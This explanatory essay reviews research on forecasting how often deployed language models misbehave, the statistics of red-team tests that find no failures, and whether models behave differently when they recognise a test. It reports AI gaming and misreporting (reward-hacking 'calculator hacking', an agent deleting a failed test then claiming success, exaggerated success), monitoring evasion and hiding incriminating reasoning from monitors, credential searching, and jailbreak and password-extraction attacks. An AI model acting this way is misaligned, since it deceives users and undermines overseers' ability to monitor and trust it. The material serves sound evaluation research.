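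Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation did better on behaviours whose rates changed a lot. It beat the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. However, nobody can tell before the release which behaviours will change a lot, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on those that do.

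One reason is that the simulation has consistent biases. It understated harassment for all four models, so its low figure for GPT-5.4 looked like an improvement over GPT-5.2's real rate. A developer could allow for this by also simulating the old model, then applying the percentage change between the two simulated rates to the old model's real rate. For harassment, this would have raised the forecast from 36.5 to about 54 per 100,000, much closer to the observed 63.4. But it would have made some other forecasts worse, including the one for sexual content.

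The simulation came closer to the observed rates than estimates from the Challenging Prompts did for six of the nine kinds of content (p = 0.047). But the researchers based those estimates on how scores and rates had varied together across the three earlier models, which is very little data. After GPT-5.4 passed every prompt about non-violent crime, the estimate from the prompts put its rate in use at 0.7 per 100,000, when the observed rate was 11.4.

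The team publicly registered a set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, but before looking at the results, it made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on April 20. The main findings come from the April set, which the team made without knowing the outcomes but after people had begun to use the model. The March forecasts didn't clearly beat either the no-change forecast (p = 0.64) or the Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13).

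Williams and colleagues disclose all of this, as well as two mistakes they corrected after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections made their method look worse. Because of the late changes, they don't treat its advantage over the Challenging Prompts as confirmed.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The largest error concerned what the researchers call calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 had begun to use its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for information. OpenAI describes this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers intended. A user might trust an answer more because the model appears to have looked it up.

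A human red team would probably not have thought of this behaviour in advance, and it was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues know of in the conversations they studied. Their automated audit found it in simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, so the audit would have caught it before release. This supports the claim that replaying real conversations can reveal harms nobody has listed. But it is a single retrospective success with a fairly common behaviour, and the researchers describe it as limited evidence.

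Williams and colleagues were much less successful at forecasting how often calculator hacking would happen. They put the rate at 11.0 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and forecast that it would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. For a service that sends 100 million replies a day, the forecast rate would mean 1,700 cases a day and the actual rate 35,200.

The forecast could have been wrong for two reasons. People may have asked GPT-5.4 different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, making the sampled conversations out of date. The simulated software and tools around the model may also have differed from those in the real product. To separate these sources of error, the researchers ran a second simulation in which GPT-5.4 replied to a sample of its own users' conversations.

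Let F be the original forecast, S the rate in the second simulation and O the rate observed in real use. The total error then splits into two factors:

O/F = (O/S) × (S/F)

The first factor, O/S, compares the same model on the same kind of conversations, so any difference must come from the environment. The second, S/F, compares the same model in the same simulated environment, so any difference must come from the conversations. One factor can also be above 1 while the other is below 1, in which case they partly cancel.

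For calculator hacking, O/F is 35.2 divided by 1.7, or about 21. Williams and colleagues found that, with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for any of the 20 behaviours would have been about 2.5-fold. S was therefore at most about 4.3 per 100,000, so the environment accounts for at least an eightfold error.

The researchers suspect that the main cause was a software problem, which they say they have since fixed. Their simulation didn't run the model through the same system that serves ChatGPT users. A software cause would be encouraging, because a developer can repair its own software but can't control what people will ask next month. However, the study doesn't include new forecasts from the repaired system. Until there are some, a surprising forecast could result from either a real risk or a fault in the simulation, and OpenAI acknowledges that such doubts make the method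 harder to rely on for launch decisions.

Rates in real use are also unstable. The typical behaviour's rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between one model and the next. Updates to the product's standing instructions may explain part of this. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think that using only the most recent ones might have been better.

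### Simulated tools for coding agents

An agent that writes software is harder to simulate than a chatbot. It may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or send requests over a network, and each result affects what it does next. Recreating the exact environment of an old task is often impractical, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast.

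OpenAI's solution is to simulate the tools with a second language model. If the agent asks for a list of the files in a folder, the second model writes a plausible list. OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent.

The tool simulator had access to a record of the original task, including any tools that had failed. It also had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run some commands. It could search a database of past tool requests and results, and read from network services without changing anything on them.

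To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed another model the real continuation of a task and a simulated one, and asked which was real. The model chose the simulation 11.6% of the time with none of the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

A simulation can look realistic and still produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour, so the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself. OpenAI described the resulting rates as just about within the margin of error of the real ones. That suggests the simulated environment was fairly accurate, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model.

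OpenAI has since used the method on GPT-6 Astra. The system card compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 Codex tasks. An automated monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). Most kinds of less serious misbehaviour also became rarer, although Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

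The gap between 34 and 73 is too large to be due to chance, but some of it may come from the measurement. The monitor judges an action partly by reading the model's written reasoning. According to the same OpenAI document, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. The simulation was also less convincing than in the earlier study, passing for real 42.6% of the time.

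OpenAI presents the result mainly as evidence about risk inside the company, because customers use the agent differently. The system card came out at the same time as the model, so it contains forecasts but doesn't compare them with what Astra did after release.

### Users, uses and attacks that the simulation misses

For the ChatGPT forecasts, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. Someone in distress or planning a crime might well prefer a temporary chat. The researchers made the same exclusions when they measured the real rates, so a forecast could match those rates perfectly and still be wrong about ChatGPT as a whole.

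The forecast and the rate measured after release also depend on the same judge, a version of GPT-5 Thinking. If it misses half the failures both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high. A judge that wrongly flagged 5 in every 100,000 harmless replies would count about as many self-harm failures as the study found in real use, even if there were none. OpenAI had checked these judges in earlier work, but Williams and colleagues accept that they may be imperfect.

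For many kinds of dishonesty, the judge also needs to read the model's reasoning. It can't easily tell an invented fact from an honest mistake unless the reasoning shows that the model deliberately made the claim up. If future models reveal less of their reasoning, both the forecast and the observed rate will leave out some failures.

The simulation also stops after one reply, which is a limitation. It can catch a safeguard that fails late in a long conversation, because some of the sampled conversations are long, but an older model wrote all the earlier replies in them. A new model that flattered people from the first message might lead them to write very different things by the twentieth. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. Even so, the rate at which GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance was three times the forecast, and Williams and colleagues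 don't explain why.

Old conversations also can't show how people will use a new feature. If a developer gives its chatbot access to users' bank accounts, nobody will have asked the previous version to move money. The four models in the study were fairly similar, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would work as well if a model's abilities suddenly expanded.

New attacks are also missing from past conversations, because people look for ways around a model's safeguards after its release. A method they discover in May won't appear in conversations from March. Red-teaming is most valuable in these situations, where the simulation helps least, because red-teamers can search for new methods in advance.

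OpenAI doesn't expect the method, at the scale of these experiments, to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and a catastrophic failure might be far rarer. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and then correct the rates for the imbalance. This would combine the red-teamer's attention to hard cases with an estimate of how often they arise.

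### Public conversations and checks by outsiders

OpenAI's researchers made all the forecasts, using data that only OpenAI holds. No one outside the company appears to have published a replication. The researchers did test whether outsiders could make useful forecasts from public data.

Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to make their chats public in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts' average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

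*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion study by two members of the team (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), reports that GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking in the WildChat replays about as often as it had in real use. This is impressive because those conversations took place long before the model existed. But for the six behaviours most closely tied to using tools or carrying out long tasks, prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains little of that kind of work. Around two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of only a greeting.

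Outside testers also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When the researchers hid it from the judge, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviours rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Judgements of whether a model had concealed its uncertainty worsened the most.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They had each model reply to 10,000 prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies it classified as misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

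This agreement bears on the claim that red-teaming ranks systems correctly, because Petri works much like an automated red-teamer and WildChat consists of fairly ordinary requests. If the agreement holds up, invented attacks may rank models well even though they can't predict harm rates. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest the rankings may agree because Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as making things up, rather than the dangerous behaviour it was built to find. They also concede that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. An older judge produced almost the same ranking, but it also came from OpenAI. Without harm rates from the other companies, nobody can check either ranking against real use.

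Outsiders can sometimes measure real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection and some from Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent exaggerating its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then said it had converted the tests.

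These rates are more than ten times those in OpenAI's simulation of Astra and Sol, but that doesn't mean OpenAI's figures were too low, because the two studies used different agents, tasks and definitions of a severe failure. Zhang also counted whole sessions, while OpenAI judged only the agent's final turn. To check one of OpenAI's forecasts, an outsider would need the exact instructions OpenAI gave its judge and a sample of real conversations with the same model.

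Other researchers start with invented situations and try to make them more like real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model simulates the test environment and drafts several versions of each step. A copy of the model under test suggests how to make the drafts more realistic, and the simulator continues with the most realistic one. For coding tasks, the researchers also run the model under test inside software like that used by real agents. This approach can test dangerous situations that hardly ever occur in ordinary conversations. But because the situations are invented, the share that go wrong doesn't show how often the same failure would happen in real use.

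## What a test that finds nothing proves about rare harms

Suppose testers send a chatbot 520 harmful requests and it refuses every one. This result is more reassuring about common failures than rare ones. The testers would almost certainly have found a flaw that affected one request in 50, but they would almost certainly have missed a flaw that affected one in 100,000. Replaying real conversations doesn't solve this problem, because the samples that Williams and colleagues used are also too small to measure the rarest failures.

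### How often an unsafe system passes by luck

Let p be the harm rate on the test, meaning the chance that any one request draws a harmful reply. Each request then has a 1 − p chance of passing. If the results are independent, so that one gives no information about the others, the chance that all n requests pass is (1 − p)^n.

A system that fails once in every thousand requests has a 59% chance (0.999^520) of showing no failures in a test of 520 requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives this chance for a range of harm rates and test sizes.

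| True harm rate | 520 requests | 2,100 requests | 10,000 requests | 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, contains 520. The largest of the eight collections that Kaur examined has 2,100.

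The same formula gives the highest harm rate that is still plausible after a clean result. Statisticians usually rule out a rate if it would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". For 520 requests, the exact limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

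The 0.57% limit is the highest harm rate that the result hasn't ruled out, not an estimate of the true rate. A harm rate of one in a thousand is well below it, so a system with that rate can easily pass the test.

Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can't rule out a death rate of 3%.

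*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, adds that when a study finds no harm, readers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. In red-teaming, this depends on how many harmful replies the judge catches. If the judge misses half of them, finding none in 520 requests still allows a true harm rate of up to about 1.15%.

Some statisticians object to relying on the upper limit at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using the limit in later decisions can backfire, and that people should combine the test result with everything else they know. Suppose a developer uses 100 requests to test for a familiar, well-controlled fault and 3,000 to test for a little-understood one, and finds neither. The upper limits are 3% and 0.1%, so a manager who took them at face value would put all the effort into the familiar fault. *Exploring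 the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar paradox in drug regulation, where the rule of three can make a side effect unseen in trials look more common than it is.

### One harm per 100,000 messages, a billion times over

One harmful reply per 100,000 messages would amount to about 10,000 harmful replies per billion messages. People send language models billions of queries a day.

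A test of 520 requests would miss this problem 99.5% of the time. The developer would need about 300,000 independent requests to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. If the developer has only a clean result on 520 requests, the upper limit of 0.57% allows for as many as 5.7 million harmful replies in a billion, even if the test requests were perfectly typical of what users send.

A buyer comparing two products by their benchmark scores may miss a large difference in how often they fail. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) repeated 90 prompts 100 times each on every model it tested, and warns that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in the number of failures at scale.

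### When a clean result outweighs one failure

Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, nevertheless thinks that critics of safety benchmarks have gone too far. The argument compares a riskier hypothesis, that a system's harm rate is p, with a safer one, that the rate is half of p. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a test result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and it measures how strongly the result favours one of them. Multiplying the odds someone held before the test by this ratio gives the odds they should hold afterwards.

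A system with a harm rate of 1% would get through 520 requests without a failure 0.54% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% would do so 7.4% of the time, nearly 14 times as often. If a tester thought a system was equally likely to have either rate, a test with no failures should move the odds to nearly 14 to 1 in favour of the lower one. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the riskier system passes 59% of the time and the safer one 77%, so the odds move only to 1.3 to 1.

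The table applies this to a clean result and to a single failure in 520 requests, using Kaur's figures converted into odds.

| Harm rate of the riskier system | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 to 1 for the safer | 6.8 to 1 for the safer |
| 1 in 200 | 3.7 to 1 for the safer | 1.8 to 1 for the safer |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 to 1 for the safer | 1.5 to 1 for the riskier |
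| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 to 1 for the safer | 1.9 to 1 for the riskier |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.003 to 1 for the safer | 2.0 to 1 for the riskier |

For a test of this size, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the riskier system's failure rate is about 1.3 per 1,000. The clean result is the stronger evidence at higher rates and the weaker at lower ones. The rate at which the two are equal falls as the test grows, to about 7 per million with 100,000 requests.

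The top half of the table is easy to overinterpret. If the riskier system fails 1% of the time, it should fail about five times in 520 requests, so a single failure is also reassuring. A failure counts against the system only when the riskier rate is below about 2.7 per 1,000. Because of this reversal, which Kaur mentions, a clean result outweighs an opposing failure only when the riskier rate is in a narrow range, from about 1.3 to 2.7 per 1,000.

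If one system produces a very rare harm twice as often as another, a clean result barely changes the odds that testers have the riskier one. A failure changes those odds by a factor of two at most, because the riskier system is only twice as likely to produce one. But a failure that testers can reproduce is also strong evidence that the system can produce the harmful output. If the testing procedure gives a false alarm 1% of the time, a reproduced failure favours that conclusion by about 100 to 1. No realistic number of clean results could be equally strong evidence that the system can't produce the output, since a system that produces it very rarely will nearly always pass.

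### What a developer may claim

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds within a given testing budget. A developer can work backwards from the factor it wants to the number of requests the test needs. Kaur sets this out in a table of claims, all of which assume the system passed every request.

| Claim | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
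|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below a stated limit | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds have shifted twofold towards the safer system | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system this harmful would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have shifted tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have shifted a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

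The shift in the odds that a developer should aim for depends on the stakes. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the system is safe, it should ask for a hundredfold shift. A public benchmark can provide that when the harm rate in question is 1%, but at a rate of one in 10,000 it would need about 92,000 requests.

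Kaur treats 100,000 independent requests as the most a developer could feasibly run. If the harm rate is below about 1.4 per 100,000, a clean result from a test that size can't shift the odds even twofold. The 100,000 limit is a judgment, and automated testing has made large tests cheaper, but a test ten times larger would only lower the threshold to 1.4 per million. For harms rarer than that, Kaur wants developers to admit that clean results can't certify safety and to say what other evidence they are relying on.

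A developer can also broaden the definition of the harm so that more replies count. If complete instructions for a weapon are too rare to measure, the judge could also count replies that give a single useful step. This higher rate is easier to measure, but an upper limit on it is not an estimate of how often the system gives complete instructions.

Comparing two systems takes more data than putting an upper limit on the harm rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1%, a tester would need about 3,700 requests for each system. With AdvBench's 520 requests, the chance is about 23%.

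### Attacks that can tell safe systems from unsafe ones

The harm rate in these calculations also depends on the attacker. A skilled red-teamer who adapts to each refusal will break systems that would pass any fixed list of requests, so that red-teamer's failure to break a system may be much stronger evidence of safety than a pass on such a list.

How strongly an unsuccessful attack campaign suggests that a system is acceptable depends on the chance that the campaign would succeed against an unsafe system (q₁) and the chance that it would succeed against an acceptable one (q₀). An unsuccessful campaign multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁). If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, those odds rise ninefold. If the riskier system failed once in a thousand requests, a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 requests without a failure to raise the odds by the same amount.

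If an attack works on 90% of unsafe systems and also on 90% of acceptable ones, its failure tells testers nothing about whether a system is safe. This could happen if the judge counted any mildly rude reply as a success, since most chatbots will produce one eventually. If the rates were 90% and 85%, five independent failed campaigns would shift the odds less than one failed campaign using an attack that works on 90% of unsafe systems but few acceptable ones. An attack success rate gives only one of the two probabilities, so testers can't use it alone to work out how much a clean result is worth, even if they have met every condition for comparing such rates.

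Kaur invented these percentages as an illustration. Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, a model that testers know is unsafe, just as testing a smoke alarm requires smoke. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but hardly ever report how often their red teams break them. Anthropic came close when it reran its testers' prompts on a model with no safety training. About 16% worked, so weak prompts don't explain the 0.5% success rate against the classifiers. Estimating q₀ is even harder because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe enough.

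### Why a hundred linked probes are one trial

An expert might send a chatbot a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply. Putting n = 100 into the formula would be a mistake, because the messages all reflect one person's ideas and blind spots. If the expert never thinks of the trick that works, another hundred similar messages may not help.

Suppose 30% of experts would find a certain flaw in an afternoon. The chance that one expert misses it is 70%, however many messages that person sends. If ten experts work separately, the chance that they all miss it is 0.7^10, or about 3%. Kaur therefore counts one expert's whole campaign as a single trial. A second trial requires a different person, or a fresh run of an automated attacker, with nothing passed on from the first. Kaur says testers are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favour by counting linked messages as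 separate trials.

About 183 people failed to find a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's closed test of its classifiers, while one of 339 participants found one in the later public test. If one attacker in 339 can find such a jailbreak, a group of 183 will find none 58% of the time. So the two results would be compatible even if the test conditions had been the same. The calculation is rough because participants varied in skill and hours spent.

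### Near-duplicate requests

The requests in a fixed benchmark aren't fully independent either, because writers often produce many of them from one template, and a model that refuses one request from a template will probably refuse the others.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the average number of requests in a family and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. Dividing the number of requests by the design effect gives roughly the equivalent number of independent requests. With families of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 requests provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper limit after a clean result then rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur calls this a first approximation and recommends a statistical model that directly represents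 the links between requests.

Many of the requests in AdvBench are near-duplicates. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, scored the similarity of each pair of requests and found that over 45% of the requests were nearly identical to another at a threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, at 16% under the looser threshold.

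Some researchers have begun to report the problem in their own tests. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, uses 200 harmful queries but counts only 162 as effectively unique. All the repetition came from a set of questions about laboratory protocols. *FUSE* calculates that treating the 200 as independent would make an ordinary margin of error too narrow by a factor of 1.11. The effect would be larger for a test that found no failures, because the rule of three divides by the number of queries rather than its square root. The upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1.5% to about 1.9%.

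But similarly worded requests can produce very different results. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. When they asked Microsoft's Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the chance of a harmful reply at about one in a million. For one rewording with the same meaning, the estimate was 19%. Testers may therefore learn more from near-duplicates than the similar wording suggests, and developers need to measure ρ from the replies instead of guessing it from the requests.

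Several responses to the same prompt are also correlated. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 test prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. Testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the report didn't give the number that were harmful. Readers could estimate that between 0.3% and 3.1% of prompts sometimes fail, but they couldn't estimate the share of responses that fail, which is what matters to users. In nine such documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials, and none that described how the trials were correlated.

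### Test requests and ordinary traffic

A test that finds no harm puts an upper limit on the harm rate only for requests like those in the test. Kaur compared requests from the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 messages that real users had sent to chatbots, drawn from the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M. Kaur measured similarity first by shared words and then by meaning, using a language model. On both measures, the average similarity was a little under 0.2 between benchmark requests and under 0.06 between benchmark requests and real messages.

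The two benchmarks clearly don't represent ordinary use. But Kaur cautions that the study compared them with messages from ordinary users, not with real attacks. The benchmarks' designers meant them to resemble attacks, so they could be far from everyday messages and still be close to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this, and thinks building one is more urgent than making the benchmarks bigger.

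It isn't safe to assume that test requests are always harder than real ones. If they were, the distance between the two would matter less, because a system that passed the harder test should do at least as well in use. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 passed every challenging prompt on extremism and still failed in real use.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

All these calculations are based only on whether each reply was harmful, so a model that nearly gave a harmful answer passes just as one that was very unlikely to give one does. Researchers can learn more from the same requests if they also measure how close each one came to producing a harmful reply.

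Sending the same request many times can reveal harms that a single try misses. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small and mid-sized models. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely reply to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. When it gave 10,000 varied replies to each, 74% got at least one harmful reply. Most of these requests had looked safe on the first try but had a small chance of getting a harmful reply.

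*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, calls this chance the request's elicitation probability. The researchers noticed that the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests grows in a regular way as the set gets larger.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 10^−8 chance of drawing a harmful reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance. The exponent halved, from −8 to −4, when the number of requests grew tenfold. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have a 10^−2 chance and the riskiest of 100,000 a 10^−1 chance. A developer who tested only 1,000 requests would almost certainly see no harmful replies, but could still forecast that one of the next 100,000 requests would draw a harmful reply about one time in ten.

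Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). A result from the statistics of extreme events suggests that the highest scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests they expect in use. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

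### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, the team had a language model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before their safety training. In most experiments they measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses responses that give the same information in other words.

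Overall, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten of the true value. Jones and colleagues report that this share was 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that assumed a bell curve had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. An underestimate could persuade a developer to release an unsafe system.

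A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real use. The team sampled whole replies and checked each for a keyword that a correct answer would contain. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest request would work more than half the time. The method also predicted fairly well how standing instructions might lead a model to choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. Its average error there was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

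These tests assumed that real use would bring the same kinds of requests, in the same proportions, as the test. The imaginary attackers, unlike real ones, didn't learn from failure. The larger sets were also at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones. Going from 1,000 requests to a billion extends the line a million-fold, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

### When a rare kind of request is missing

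Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on less convenient material. They point out that it works only if the line stays nearly straight all the way to the scale of real use and the test includes the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. If the line bends beyond the tested range, the prediction will be wrong, however careful the measurements were.

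They first tried messages labelled toxic in WildChat, the public collection that OpenAI's researchers also used. For each message, they measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst message was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

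They also built a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, and the rest were milder. By the formula for a clean result, a test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of the optimised attacks, while a test of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the forecast reflects only the milder prompts and can be far too low. If a model's reactions to common prompts reveal little about its reactions to rare ones, no method based only on common prompts can predict how it will react to the rare ones.

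To address this, they retrain the model so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. In the password game, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to reveal the password. On the toxic messages, where they changed the model as little as possible, the improvement was about threefold. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and training needed many examples of the kinds of prompt they wanted to forecast.

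### How far this answers the pessimistic result

Kaur's boundary applies to tests that record a pass or a failure on each of many independent trials. Measuring the probability that each request elicits a harmful response gives more information per request, so it can reveal dangers even when every trial passes. Kaur says the boundary would move if someone found a method that scales better for rare harms.

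Angell and colleagues used a technique called importance sampling to estimate harm rates of around one in 10,000 from only 500 replies. They made a deliberately unsafe version of a model by adjusting its internal activity, collected its harmful replies, and calculated how likely the original model would have been to write each one. If half of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original, the original's harm rate on that request is about one in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, a tester would need about 30,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing even one harmful reply at that rate.

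The estimates still depend on an automated judge, and the experiments covered single replies from models that don't reason before answering. Outside testers usually can't use the technique on a commercial model because it requires access to the model's internal workings. It also measures the risk of one request at a time. Angell and colleagues predict the risk from requests they haven't seen using the same branch of statistics as Jones and colleagues. They tested these predictions on rewordings of requests from the same benchmark.

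The forecasts are therefore more useful as evidence of danger than as evidence of safety. If the forecast is a serious failure within the first million messages, the developer has good reason to delay the release, even if the exact figure is wrong. To rely on a forecast of no failure, the developer has to assume that the test included every dangerous kind of request. A larger benchmark of familiar requests can't support that assumption, but a red team can make it more plausible by searching for the missing kinds.

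## Whether systems behave the same under test as in use

The calculations about rare harms assume that a system given the same requests fails as often in use as under test. That could be false for two reasons, and running more test requests addresses neither. A model may behave differently when something about a request suggests a test. The same model may also have different instructions, tools or filters in the product people use than in the system the testers attacked.

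### How often GPT-5.2 recognised a test

"Evaluation awareness" is a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways in GPT-5.2 as part of their work on forecasting harm from real conversations.

In the most direct test, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the full record of a conversation or task and said whether it came from ordinary use or from an evaluation. This measures whether the model can tell the two apart, but it doesn't show whether the model considered the question during the task. The researchers also had a monitor read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote while it worked, and look for explicit statements that this was a test of its alignment, meaning how far it behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about the oversight process, such as how a grader will score the answer.

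| Source of the transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Stated in its reasoning that this was an alignment test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
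| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
| AIME (maths competition) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private question set) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labeled 98.9% to 100% of those from each kind of traditional test as tests. It seems to have relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved people trying out the chatbot's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

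The other two measures vary much more. Most of the 26.8% for scheming comes from one of the 15 tests in that group, which concerned sabotage of a safety evaluation and supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts. In that test, GPT-5.2 said it was being tested in 43.7% of transcripts. In eight of the other 14 tests it never said so, although it could identify nearly all of them as tests when asked.

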